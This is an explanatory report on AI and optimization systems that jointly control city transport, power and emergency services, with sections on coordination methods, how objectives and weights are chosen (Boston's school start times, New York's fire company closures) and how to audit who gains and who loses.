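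In the limit version, the coordinator assigns each system a share of the capacity from the start. It might give the buses 3 MW, the vans 3 and the homes 4. The buses' controller reports that another megawatt would save 300 points, and the homes' controller reports that losing one would add 120, so the coordinator moves one megawatt from the homes to the buses. This gives the best allocation, and the total never exceeds 10 MW along the way. Teaching slides from KTH, a Swedish technical university, state that every intermediate allocation under this method respects the shared limit.

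Decomposition gives an auditor a record of the prices or limits and of each controller's replies. Each service can keep the formula behind its replies private, which makes separate organisations more willing to take part but hides the reasons for the replies. An auditor who saw only the messages about the feeder could tell that the homes' controller had valued a megawatt at 120 points, but would need the utility's formula to find out why.

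### What joint control has gained in simulations

Researchers have studied the link between roads and power mostly through electric-vehicle charging. They report gains from joint control that range from about a tenth of a percent to the prevention of blackouts, depending largely on what they compare it with.

*Optimal Multi-Modal Transportation and Electric Power Flow* (Qiu, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 electric cars commuting between 16 neighbourhoods and one workplace. Under separate control, the model planned the journeys first, the cars charged as soon as they could, and the power system met the resulting load. Under joint control, the model planned journeys, charging and power together. The overall financial result improved by 3.6%, mainly because charging moved towards midday and the cost of the controllable generator fell by 28%. Travel and queuing costs did not change.

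Qiu and colleagues describe the 3.6% gain as specific to their case and expect larger gains in a full-sized city. The figure still calls for caution, because a simple timer that delayed charging might have captured some of the gain without any joint optimization. The homes, workplace and junctions also used about 5.6% less energy under joint control, and revenue from them fell. The total improved because generating costs fell by more than revenue did, which does not mean that everyone received the same service more cheaply.

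The Dallas–Fort Worth study is much larger, with 150,000 shared taxis serving about 400,000 trips in ten hours. Rossi and colleagues compared joint control with a fleet that planned its charging around fixed electricity prices, as if its own demand could not change them. The fleet added about $248,000 to total electricity spending under separate control and $230,000 under joint control, which is 7.3% less. They describe this as a cut in the fleet's own electricity bill, but their detailed results show that bill falling by only 3.5%. The saving was roughly 0.05% of everyone's electricity spending, which was about $40 million. Passengers' travel times were identical under both.

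The results changed sharply when batteries cost a tenth as much. The fleet could then profit from buying and selling power much more actively, still assuming that prices would not change. Separate control added $936,000 to electricity spending, four times as much as joint control did. In another simulation, with 450,000 taxis and uncertain demand, separate control left 61 megawatt-hours of electricity undelivered and raised the region's average electricity price by half. Joint control avoided the blackouts and kept the price almost unchanged, but the average journey took about two minutes longer.

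The operator of a fleet that size would probably notice that the fleet was moving the price of electricity in Texas and adjust its plans. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the danger of ignoring the link between the two systems than of what joint control would add to competent separate control.

*On the Interaction between Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Estandia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2019) simulated about 122,000 commuting trips in Orange County, California, by electric taxis that charged from 14 local power networks. The utility's real network data were confidential, so the simulation used a copy of the same model feeder for every network. Controlling the taxis and power networks together removed more than 99% of the transformer overload and half of the total voltage violation. These gains went to the utility, but the fleet's operating costs rose by 3.1% because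 taxis drove to more distant chargers and charged later in the day, when power cost more. A separate fleet operator would have no financial reason to accept the higher costs unless someone compensated it.

Alizadeh, Wai and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Pricing to Manage Electric Vehicles in Coupled Power and Transportation Networks*, found a gain of at most 0.1% in total cost for about 22,600 electric cars in a simplified San Francisco Bay Area. But they valued a driver's time at 6 cents an hour, about one four-hundredth of the value in the Dallas study. They acknowledge that this looks low and say that using retail electricity prices would raise it tenfold. Because the two studies value drivers' time so differently, their percentages do not measure the same thing.

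*Dynamic cooperation of transportation and power distribution networks* shows that the results of joint control depend on the weight given to each network. It reports three solutions from one joint model: one that puts the road network first, one that puts the power network first, and a compromise. A city that hears of a gain from joint control should therefore ask which of these solutions produced it and what happened to the other network.

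These comparisons support the claim that coordinating charging with the grid can prevent serious overloads. None of them includes parcel deliveries or real traffic signals, so any figure for the gain from running all of a city's services together would be a guess.

### One optimizer or several

The basic argument for a single optimizer is that a plan can be the best available for each service and still be poor for the city. *Optimal Operation of Interdependent Power Systems and Electrified Transportation Networks* (2017) makes this argument, warning that optimizing power and transportation separately may reach only a local optimum, a plan that no small change can improve even though a better one exists. For example, if a utility sets vehicle charging prices to relieve crowded power lines, drivers may head for the same cheap charger and jam the road outside. *Optimal Pricing of Electric Vehicle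 Charging on Coupled Power-Transportation Network* (2025) criticizes earlier work on such prices for considering the power network and neglecting road users.

When networks are planned separately, an upgrade can make things worse. In Braess's paradox, a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver chooses the route that looks quickest. Mou and Qin (2025), in *Braess' Paradoxes in Coupled Power and Transportation Systems*, showed that upgrading one network can also raise costs in another. In their simulation of 15,000 electric cars, widening the road between Fremont and San Jose raised the cost of generating electricity by about 6.4%, because it changed where drivers charged and shifted demand towards an expensive generator. In a modified version, strengthening one power line raised travel costs by about 1.0% and generating costs by 5.2%. Mou and Qin chose loads and line capacities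 that made congestion likely, so their examples don't show that the paradox is common.

Supporters of several coordinated controllers can accept all of this, because coordination does not require a single controller. Rossi and colleagues proved that, in their model, the right electricity prices lead a self-interested fleet operator and self-interested power generators to the same plan that a joint optimizer would choose. The fleet operator and the grid operator can find those prices by exchanging only proposed charging schedules and prices, so the fleet operator keeps its passengers' trips private and the grid operator keeps generating costs private. This is a considerable advantage for a city whose transport department and utility are separate organisations with separate legal duties.

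The proof depends on conditions that a city may not meet. It assumes a perfectly competitive market, in which nobody tries to manipulate the price, but one bus company or delivery firm could dominate demand on a local feeder. It also assumes mathematically convenient costs and limits, which exclude many all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to cancel a bus. The utility also cannot learn from a price on feeder capacity that a power cut would darken the signals at a busy junction, so someone has to add that link to the model separately.

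A second argument for separate controllers is that they can achieve a lot with little coordination. Caustur, Hertoghe and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Optimization Framework for Smart Charging of Electric Bus Fleets*, reduced a bus operator's modelled operating expenses by 58% through better charging, solar panels, batteries and sales of power back to the grid. This did not require control of traffic signals or anyone else's electricity. But solar panels and storage alone accounted for a reduction of up to 56%, so the result is weak evidence about how to organise control.

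*Carbon, Cost and Capacity* (2025) is a better test because it adds no equipment. It covers a bus depot that shares a grid connection with a neighbouring business, whose demand was partly simulated. When the depot planned its charging separately, its demand peaked at 272 kilowatts and the business's at 404, so the connection would have to carry 676 if the peaks coincided. When the depot planned its charging around the business's demand, the combined peak was 522 kilowatts, 23% lower. The depot needed a forecast of that demand, but no control over it. The true saving could be smaller, since the separate peaks might not coincide.

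Smaller problems also take less time to compute. The Orange County model reduced the road network to 20 points and still had more than 6 million variables. Estandia and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation limits their method to coarse road networks like this one. They intended it to measure the possible benefit of coordination, not to run a fleet. The Dallas controller shows that a simplified version can run in minutes, but every simplification removes some detail that may matter to somebody. Faster computers will also reduce computing time.

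Exchanging prices also takes time. Alizadeh and colleagues needed about 100 rounds to bring the road and grid operators into agreement, and Boyd notes that the intermediate plans often exceed capacity. These plans do no harm if software completes all the rounds before anyone acts. But if the grid operator posts each price to real drivers and waits for their response, the overloads actually happen, and the operator has to buy reserve generating capacity to cover them. A joint optimizer, or a coordinator who assigns limits, avoids this problem.

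The evidence is stronger for a shared model than for a shared controller. Mou and Qin needed a model of both the roads and the grid to calculate charging prices that prevent their paradoxes. With such a model, prices or limits can handle much of the coordination between services that compete for the same feeder or road. A single optimizer is more useful where one service changes how another functions, as when a power cut disables traffic signals, or where conditions change too quickly for separate controllers to coordinate.

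### Where the calculation goes wrong

Joint control relies on a model of the links between services, which are often what each department knows least about. If the model omits that the example feeder also supplies traffic signals, cutting power there looks less harmful than it is. If the model lists the feeder's capacity as 10 MW when a hot cable can safely carry only 9.5 MW, an "optimal" plan that uses the full 10 MW overloads the cable by half a megawatt.

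Estandia and colleagues could measure this kind of error because they tested their plans on a more exact model of the grid than the one the optimizer used. Under joint control, serious voltage violations fell by three quarters, from 21,734 to 5,467. Total violations fell by less than 4% and remained above 45,000, even though the plans met the voltage limits in the optimizer's approximate model. A city could test its own system's plans in the same way before launch.

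Forecasts are another source of error. *Optimal Electric Bus Depot Charging* (2026) points out that a charging plan based only on expected demand may be infeasible. Buses that meet heavy traffic or run their air conditioning all day return with emptier batteries than the plan assumed, and may not be ready for their next departure. The Dallas controller performed well despite random errors of about 10% in its estimates of travel demand and 5% in its estimates of power demand. Those tests did not cover failed sensors or late data.

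Late data can cause controllers to overcorrect even when every reading is accurate. Suppose the feeder carries 8 MW and has room for 2 more. Two controllers each detect the spare capacity and turn on 2 MW of chargers, which raises the load to 12 MW. At the next reading, each detects the 2 MW overload and turns off 2 MW, so the load returns to 8 MW and the cycle repeats. If each controller responded to only half the gap, the load would rise to 10 MW and stay there. A single optimizer would avoid this conflict between controllers, but it could still turn on 2 MW twice if its second reading dated from before its first action. It has to keep track of commands whose effects have not yet appeared in the data.

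Alizadeh and colleagues found the same pattern between a road operator and a grid operator, without any faulty data. When electricity cost the same everywhere, the road operator sent drivers along the quickest routes, and charging at Fairfield rose to 57 megawatt-hours. The grid operator responded by raising Fairfield's price from about $57 to $67 per megawatt-hour. The road operator then moved drivers elsewhere, and charging at Fairfield fell to 44 megawatt-hours. Prices evened out and the drivers came back. The best joint plan kept charging at Fairfield at 50 megawatt-hours. With more cars on the road, the swings could overload power lines and force the grid operator to cut supply.

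Smaller price changes would dampen the swings, but the operators would take longer to agree. Alizadeh and colleagues add that finding the right price by trial and error works only if traffic settles much faster than travel demand and electricity costs change. On an evening during a heat wave, when both can change within minutes, the operators might still be adjusting to conditions that had already passed.

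## Who chooses the objectives, and how

A solver can find the best plan for almost any set of weights, but somebody has to supply the weights. Councils rarely set them directly. They adopt an aim in words, such as reliable buses, and other people turn it into numbers over the following months, usually leaving less of a public record at each step.

### From a public aim to a number

Suppose a council resolves that public transport should come before private cars. The minutes record who voted for the resolution, but a signal controller can't follow it as written. The transport department therefore chooses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the aim. Delay at junctions is a natural choice because detectors already record it. The only record of that decision may be a line in a technical specification.

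Using delay at junctions as the proxy leaves open whose delay counts. At one junction, a bus carrying 60 people and 20 cars carrying 26 people are waiting on different approaches, and whichever side goes second waits an extra 30 seconds. A formula that counts vehicles favours the cars by 20 to 1, but one that counts people favours the bus by 60 to 26. Holding the bus would delay its passengers by 30 minutes in total, while holding the cars would delay their occupants by 13 minutes. Both formulas measure delay at junctions, so both comply with the specification.

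An engineer could keep the vehicle count and give each bus a higher weight. At this junction, a bus would have to count as more than 20 cars to go first. With a weight of 10, the cars would still go first, by 20 to 10, though a councillor who saw that weight in a report might think it generous enough. The engineer or the vendor enters the weight in a configuration file, which may be the only record of it until the next update overwrites it.

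Counting people also requires an assumption, because road detectors register vehicles, not passengers. Unless the bus operator sends live passenger counts, the software uses a default that nobody on the council chose, and perhaps nobody in the city. If the default is 25 people per bus, which might be a fair average over a whole day, the software scores the full bus at 25 and the cars at 26, so the cars go first.

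In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on AI and public space in Montréal, Mushkani (2026) warns that cities that treat such systems as neutral tools leave these choices to market incentives, vendor defaults or technical convenience. Mushkani proposes that cities keep a register of values and a log of disagreements. For this junction, a useful entry would record the default of 25, where it came from and who approved it, and note that the bus would go first if the default were 27.

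The City of Boston's *Getting Our Future Out of Traffic* describes a pilot that gives school buses priority at six intersections to help the 1,500 pupils who still arrive late each day. The software learns how door openings, wheelchair ramps and the time of day affect each bus, so that it can better predict when the bus will reach the signal. Better predictions help the signal turn green at the right moment, but someone still has to decide how long a public bus on the cross street should wait.

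### Weights, rankings and limits

The form of the objective affects how much a council can control. A weighted sum sets how much of one service is worth giving up for another, so the system can compare any two plans, but a large enough gain for one group can then justify any loss for another. A tiny change in one weight can also shift an entire burden between groups, as in the example of the 10 MW feeder.

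A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that most people would prefer. Imagine that only three plans are available for an evening. Plan A puts 10 points of hardship on bus passengers and none on homes, plan B puts 10 points on homes and none on bus passengers, and plan C puts 6 points on each. If the weight on bus passengers is *w* and the weight on homes is 1 − *w*, the totals are:

A: 10*w*

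B: 10(1 − *w*)

C: 6

Plan C beats plan A only if *w* is above 0.6, and beats plan B only if *w* is below 0.4. No weight meets both conditions, so the system never chooses C. This can happen when the choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to cancel a bus route for the evening. A council could debate the weights for months without learning that no setting would produce the even split.

Ranking the objectives avoids having to set rates of exchange between them. The system first does as well as it can on the top objective, and considers the next one only to choose between plans that tie. Rankings are easy for councillors to understand and debate, and engineers have long used them, for instance in the flood manual for Australia's Wivenhoe Dam. But exact ties are rare when software measures delays to a fraction of a second. If ambulance delay ranks first, the system would hold every bus in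 the district for ten minutes to save an ambulance one second. Engineers can add a tolerance, so that any plan within five seconds of the best ambulance time counts as a tie. But someone still has to choose the tolerance, which determines how much bus delay the city accepts for the ambulance.

Hard limits let a council guarantee a minimum, such as a rule that no bus may wait more than 60 seconds at a signal. If the council set a similar cap on hardship for each group, the system would select a compromise like plan C. But a limit does not make the system do better than the minimum. A bus that waits 59 seconds at each of 20 signals loses almost 20 minutes without breaking the rule. Limits can also conflict, as when two buses on crossing roads have both waited 59 seconds. The software then needs a rule for which limit to relax, and if the council has not set one, a programmer will have to.

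Most cities would probably need limits for the few harms that no gain elsewhere should justify, a ranking of those limits for emergencies, and weights for everything else. A council could reasonably vote on the limits and their ranking. It would find the weights much harder to judge without seeing how they affect particular people, as Boston's schools discovered.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools spent $120 million in 2016 taking nearly 30,000 pupils to school in 650 buses. In 2017 they held a competition for software that could redesign bus routes and school start times. The two are linked because a bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes what followed in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory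 Review, 2019).

The school district had asked residents about their priorities and settled on several goals. It wanted more high schools to start after 8 a.m., because early starts deprive teenagers of sleep, and fewer elementary schools to finish after 4 p.m., so that young children could get home before dark. It also wanted to accommodate pupils with special needs, spend less on buses and share desirable start times more equally between racial groups. The district did not choose another proposed goal, "minimizing overall change in the system", according to The Regulatory Review.

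The algorithm did well on its assigned goals. About 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing timetable, that was the most common slot only among white pupils, and only 39% of them had it. But the plan would have changed the start time of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more.

A more equal timetable for elementary schools could still be unpopular. WGBH (2017) reported that 10% of white pupils, 31% of black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils started before 8 a.m. before the change. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have done so. This would have almost eliminated the racial gap, but many more black and Latino children would also have started early. In its goals, the district treated an early finish for young children as a benefit, while many parents saw the early start as a burden.

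The Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the new schedule on 6 December 2017, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. Families learned that month that some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. and that some parents would have to manage three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan in a letter posted on 22 December, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

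Members of the MIT team noticed that most of the critics at one meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. But two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the new timetable, because poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange work and childcare. The district's equity statement had recognized that the change might be especially hard for these households. Equity could have meant equal shares of early starts, equal disruption, or start times that reflected each family's needs. The plan equalized start times, but its opponents were also concerned about disruption.

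Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have accepted the schedule as better overall if they had understood its goals. Goodman allows that too many families might have found it unacceptable however well the district explained it. The civil rights groups' objection fits Goodman's reading, since they understood the plan's purpose but disputed its effect on poor families. The team could have rerun the algorithm with a higher weight on stability. That would probably have kept more of the old inequality, but residents never got to choose between such versions.

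Boston did keep the algorithm's bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the algorithm cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, before the dispute over start times. The district saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million by not changing start times. Staff still adjust the routes after talking to drivers, principals and parents, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). Families could therefore contact staff about a bad bus stop, whereas the start-time plan had no procedure for individual appeals.

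Bus efficiency continued to influence school start times after the 2017 protest stopped one timetable. By 2025 almost all of the district's schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, which lets most buses complete three runs each morning, according to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* (2025).

### New York's fire companies

New York's fire department had a more dangerous version of the same problem. Alarms rose from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, and in 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to help decide how to use its fire companies (crews with their engine or ladder truck). The aim was to limit deaths and damage with the resources available, and the main proxy was response time.

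*A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), a RAND report, predicts travel time in a district from its area, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate and the time companies spend on each alarm. RAND researchers commonly expressed the underlying relationship as a square root:

*D* ≈ *k*√(*A* / (*N* − *rs*))

*D* is the average distance to a fire, *A* is the district's area, *N* is the number of companies, and *k* reflects the layout of streets and stations. The average number of busy companies is the alarm rate *r* times the service time *s*, so *N* − *rs* is the average number available. A second calculation converts distance into time.

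In a district with ten fire companies, of which two are busy on average, closing one leaves seven available instead of eight and raises the average distance by about 7%. In a district of the same size with three companies that are hardly ever busy, closing one raises the average distance by about 22%. By this measure, closing a company does the least harm where companies are closest together, which in New York was in poor neighbourhoods with many fires.

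That result can be defended, since the first district would still have much shorter distances than the second. But an average can hide the worst hours. If seven of the ten companies are busy on a July evening, closing one leaves two available instead of three, and the distance rises by 22% there too. The formula reflects this only if someone enters that evening's alarm rate instead of the year's.

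The journalist Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* that this approach led to disaster. His publisher, Penguin Random House, summarizes the thesis as an intentional withdrawal of fire protection from the poorest neighbourhoods, based on RAND's models, during a decade in which fires displaced more than 600,000 people. In a passage quoted in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, Flood also describes how the department used predictions to choose which fire companies to close. The department listed the companies that made the fewest runs and whose closure was predicted to affect response time least, then asked senior chiefs to review the list. The chiefs removed companies that mattered for reasons missing from the data, such as a nearby hospital or gas tanks.

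Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the spread of disease in cities, go further in their criticism. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), they argue that fires and abandonment spread from building to building like an infection, and that cuts to the fire service set off an epidemic. If they are right, the travel-time formula has a serious gap because it takes the alarm rate as given. Slower responses would let fires destroy more housing, leading to more abandoned buildings and more alarms. A closure that seemed to do little harm in one year could raise the alarm rate in the next.

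They also dispute the stated aim, arguing that officials wanted to withdraw services from poor black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods and clear land for industry. Roger Starr, the city's housing commissioner, openly proposed such a policy, known as "planned shrinkage", in 1976. The main closures that Flood criticizes came in 1972 and 1974, so Starr's proposal cannot by itself explain them. The Wallaces reply that the city was following the policy before Starr promoted it.

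Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies* is the most detailed defence of the department. Wolfe shares a name with the fire chief, John O'Hagan, and writes from personal knowledge of him, so the account is partisan, but its figures are useful. Flood concentrates on 12 of the 375 fire companies. Seven of these closed and five moved or reorganized, most of them within three quarters of a mile. Between 1965 and 1977, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five.

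The starting date matters here. The Wallaces report that the firefighters' unions forced the city to open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods in 1968, usually to relieve overworked ones. A count that begins in 1965 includes those openings, so the Bronx could show a net gain over the whole period even if it lost much of its new protection after 1968.

Wolfe also insists that RAND supplied tools and "was not in the room" when the department made its decisions. RAND wrote in its 1974 report that recent changes to New York's fire companies were "based partially on this analysis". These statements can both be true, and they describe a familiar division of responsibility in which officials, not modellers, made the decisions but could point to the model as a reason for them.

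The department adopted the measure before anyone had fully tested how it related to fire damage. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) examined 115,000 building fires and estimated that 3 to 7% were already serious when the department dispatched a company. Arriving sooner could not have prevented those fires from becoming serious, though it might have limited them. The fires dated from 1968 to 1970, so the study could not measure the effect of the later closures. Citywide deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, while the number of firefighters fell from 14,325 to about 11,500. These totals count against the simple claim that fewer firefighters meant more deaths, but a citywide total can hide a worse result in the Bronx.

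The historian Bench Ansfield offers a different explanation in *Born in Flames*, arguing that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance (Temple University, 2025). According to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, tens of thousands of apartment buildings burned across the country in the 1970s, which suggests a cause wider than New York's closures. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* considers the link to a racially divided insurance market the book's most important contribution.

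The amount of arson is uncertain because marshals did not investigate every suspicious fire. According to Wolfe, Flood puts it below 7% in the late 1970s, while a fire chief estimated in 1977 that 25 to 40% of building fires were deliberate. Marshals confirmed between 3,600 and 4,600 cases of arson a year, or roughly 7 to 9% of the 51,000 building fires in 1977. Flood's figure may therefore count only proven cases.

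Some well-known figures for the damage are also unreliable. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* repeats the claim that one neighbourhood went from 836 buildings to nine, but Wolfe found that the census recorded 836 housing units there, and 1,009 ten years later. Elsewhere, 38 Bronx census tracts did lose at least half their housing units.

Arson and fire company closures could both have contributed to the damage, since a landlord or faulty wiring could start a fire and a late engine could let it spread. The closures may well have made the damage worse in some districts, but the evidence does not support the claim that a computer model burned down the Bronx. A better test would compare how far fires spread in districts that lost a company and in equally busy districts that kept theirs. The department continued to use average response time, which was one of three criteria when it listed 20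 companies for closure in 2011, according to a case study published by the fire officers' union, UFOA.

### Setting the weights in public

The advantage of a council vote is that voters can remove the people who cast it. Boston's committee also voted, but it approved a schedule before most families understood the consequences, and its decision lasted 16 days. A council would do better to choose between several complete plans, each produced with different weights and showing the results for particular neighbourhoods and households. It would then be approving both the weights and their known consequences.

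Citizens' panels give a small group of residents time to hear evidence and debate it before making a recommendation. Mushkani's research in Montréal gives some idea of what to expect, although it was about the quality of streets and involved only 12 people in one study and 28 in another. Structured discussion brought participants closer together on some criteria, but disagreements remained, and people agreed less about inclusivity than about some more visible features. A panel asked how to weight the AI system's objectives might therefore produce a range instead of one number. The council could choose within that range and explain its choice.

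Software can also estimate weights from people's choices. If a resident would give up a kilowatt-hour at home to save bus passengers 12 minutes but not 8, a kilowatt-hour is worth between 8 and 12 minutes to that resident. In the earlier bus depot example, the decision changed at 7.5 minutes, so a system using this resident's weight would postpone the charging. Another resident might value a kilowatt-hour at 4 minutes, and a system using that weight would start it. The method measures how much residents disagree, but someone still has to decide how to combine their answers.

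*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a system that modelled each participant's preferences and combined them by a voting rule. The researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance and local poverty. The software built a model of each participant's preferences, and the participants checked whether it represented them. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients. The system then combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option more points the higher it ranks on each list and adds up the points.

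Participants felt that the models reflected their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues found that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. The exercise also revealed inconsistencies in staff's earlier decisions. The result is promising, but the setting was favourable because participants knew the service well and each decision concerned one donation. Few residents know how losing a kilowatt-hour during a heat wave affects a stranger's household, and a joint optimizer's choices affect one another. The designers also have to decide how many votes each group gets, which is another weight they must set.

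Residents may not have a preference that the software can learn. Mushkani asked residents to compare images from an image generator with images from a version of it trained on local preferences. Their judgements favoured the trained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and 1,100 were neutral. The trained version's support was therefore 70% excluding neutral judgements, but 33% including them. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that the question needs discussion, and a city that learned its weights this way would need to report how many answers were neutral.

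Boston's consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings. The MIT team made adjustments in response, which counts against the objection that consultation is cosmetic and officials just do what they had planned. But residents discussed their priorities in the abstract and could not try the model or see how different weights would change their own mornings. Nobody built tools for this because the competition had not asked for them.

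The objection is a good reason to judge participation by whether it can change the result. A city could publish the weights before and after each consultation, give reasons for rejecting a panel's advice, and require the vendor to supply a version of the model that residents can experiment with. It could also let a panel force a second council vote. None of this ensures that the participants represent everyone. Boston's protesters clearly had influence, but many came from neighbourhoods that were already more influential than others.

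### When the controller shapes the evidence

Even a well-chosen objective can become harder to question after the system has run for several years. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment called the Traffic Governor. A digital twin is a computer model that receives data from a real system, and an agentic one can also act on that system. The Governor controls a city's signals, congestion charges, lane directions and route advice, so it affects the traffic it measures.

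The argument draws on the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict. If *θ* stands for the controller's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the traffic that results from them, the Governor looks for the settings with the lowest expected loss on the traffic they create:

*θ*\* = arg min Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

A setting is "performatively stable" if it looks best on the data collected while it is in use. It may still be worse than one the city has not tried.

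The bus and the 20 cars show how this can happen. If the signals favour the cars for a year, 25 of the 60 bus passengers might give up and drive. The bus then carries 35 people and the cars carry 51, so a formula that counts people now favours the cars as well. An engineer who checked the data would find accurate counts and no reason to change the setting. Both settings are stable, but holding the bus now delays its passengers by a total of 17.5 minutes, whereas giving the original bus priority delayed the people in the cars by only 13 minutes.

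Burr and colleagues blur this distinction when they simulate navigation software that reroutes drivers more or less aggressively, find the setting with the lowest social cost, and call it the stable one. The lowest-cost setting and a stable setting can differ, as they do at the junction. A controller that followed the formula above and counted people would predict the passengers leaving and give the bus priority.

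Burr and colleagues' larger concern is what the controller measures. A Governor that maximizes throughput would lead the city to install vehicle sensors, widen the roads that score well and discuss transport in terms of flow. If a later council wanted to encourage walking, the system might have no category for a pleasant walk and no data on people who had stopped walking because the roads were too hard to cross. They call this lock-in and see an early form of it in Singapore's road pricing, which adjusts tolls to influence traffic.

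People can still think of alternatives and justify them within such a system, although this is sometimes described as impossible. Residents can notice that a road is hard to cross, and a council can pay for pedestrian counters. The more realistic danger is that people who want change have to start without data, while those defending the existing settings have years of it. A city could reduce that advantage by regularly surveying residents about trips they have given up, and by giving buses priority on one corridor long enough for passengers to return before counting them.

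## How to audit who gains and who loses

The average wait in a city can fall while waits in one district rise. Most published results for city AI systems are averages, so an audit of who gains and who loses has to break them down by group. The auditor chooses which groups and harms to compare and what counts as normal, obtains the system's records, estimates what would have happened without the system, and compares the groups. Somebody then has to publish the result and, if it is bad enough, require the operator to make changes.

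No city appears to have published an audit of who gains and who loses from a working AI system for traffic or energy. The best guides to doing one are studies of power cuts and simulated traffic signals, which researchers have often had to carry out without the operator's records.

### Groups and harms

An auditor would usually start with groups the census already counts, by income, ethnicity, age or disability. A signal controller has no data on any of these. It prioritises one road over another, which affects poorer residents differently only if they tend to use different roads. The auditor therefore also needs a list of what the software chooses between, such as roads, bus routes and electricity feeders, and a map of who depends on each.

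*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of fairness at a junction. One concerns how long each vehicle waits, and the other guarantees each direction a set share of service. If the main road carries 100 cars and the side road 10, equal shares would give the side road ten times as much green time per car, whereas equal waits would require much more green time for the main road. An auditor who doesn't specify which kind applies could judge the same signal timings fair or unfair.

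An audit's results also depend on which harm it measures. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites evidence that minority households had significantly longer outages, while lower-income households had almost twice as many. An audit that only counted outages would find the income gap but could miss the longer outages in minority households.

Complaint counts, which cities already collect, can be a misleading measure of harm. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) used household records that Tallahassee, Florida, provided from its repairs after a hurricane. It found that outages lasted 34% longer in areas with ten or fewer repair requests than in areas with more. A ranking by complaints would have made the areas that waited longest look the least affected. The figure doesn't prove that complaining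 brings faster repairs, because some areas with few requests may simply have had few residents, and crews that restored the most homes first would have reached them late.

Other indirect measures can mislead too. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used falling visits to shops and restaurants in Houston as a sign that people could not get food. Visits fell most around downtown, in relatively well-off areas, probably because office workers had stayed at home.

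### The disparity ratio

The disparity ratio is one group's harm relative to its normal use or need, divided by the same figure for everyone else:

*R* = (*H*₁ / *B*₁) / (*H*₂ / *B*₂)

*H*₁ is the harm to the group and *B*₁ is its baseline, while *H*₂ and *B*₂ are the same figures for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the group and everyone else bore equal harm relative to their baselines, and a ratio of 2 means the group bore twice as much. In Mushkani's load-shedding simulation, the ratio for customers with medical or accessibility needs was roughly 5.6 under the weighted-cost controller and 0.7 under the rule that capped the gap.

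The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that on the hot evening the system cuts 4 kilowatt-hours from the average home in the eastern districts and 6 from the average home elsewhere. Measured in kilowatt-hours, the east does better, with a ratio of 0.67. But eastern homes normally use 8 kilowatt-hours on such an evening, and other homes use 20. Eastern homes therefore lose 50% of their normal use while other homes lose 30%, which gives a ratio of 1.67.

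Normal use is a doubtful baseline, because eastern households may use little electricity only because they can't afford more. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), which deals with repairs after disasters, treats the impact of an outage as depending on both how much electricity is missing and how vulnerable the people without it are. If every home needs 10 kilowatt-hours to stay safely cool, eastern homes are now 6 short, while the others still have 14 and no shortfall. The ratio of unmet need is then undefined, because it requires dividing by zero, so the auditor should just report the shortfalls.

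The same thing has happened with real data. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images to measure how much night-time light US neighbourhoods lost in 30 hurricanes. Neighbourhoods that ranked higher on a federal index of minority status and language lost more light, by 0.47 units for every ten percentile points. The difference was practically zero when the loss was measured as a share of each neighbourhood's normal light. When the researchers used absolute loss but controlled for normal brightness, the sign reversed, to −0.24. They are wary of that result because poor infrastructure may be one reason a neighbourhood is dim, in which case controlling for brightness hides part of the inequality.

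The choice of time window can also reverse the finding. During the evening peak, the eastern districts might lose power for two hours while everyone else loses it for one, a ratio of 2. Over the whole month, the eastern districts might lose four hours and everyone else five because of maintenance elsewhere, a ratio of 0.8. The monthly figure gives an hour at 3 a.m. in mild weather the same weight as an hour in a heat wave.

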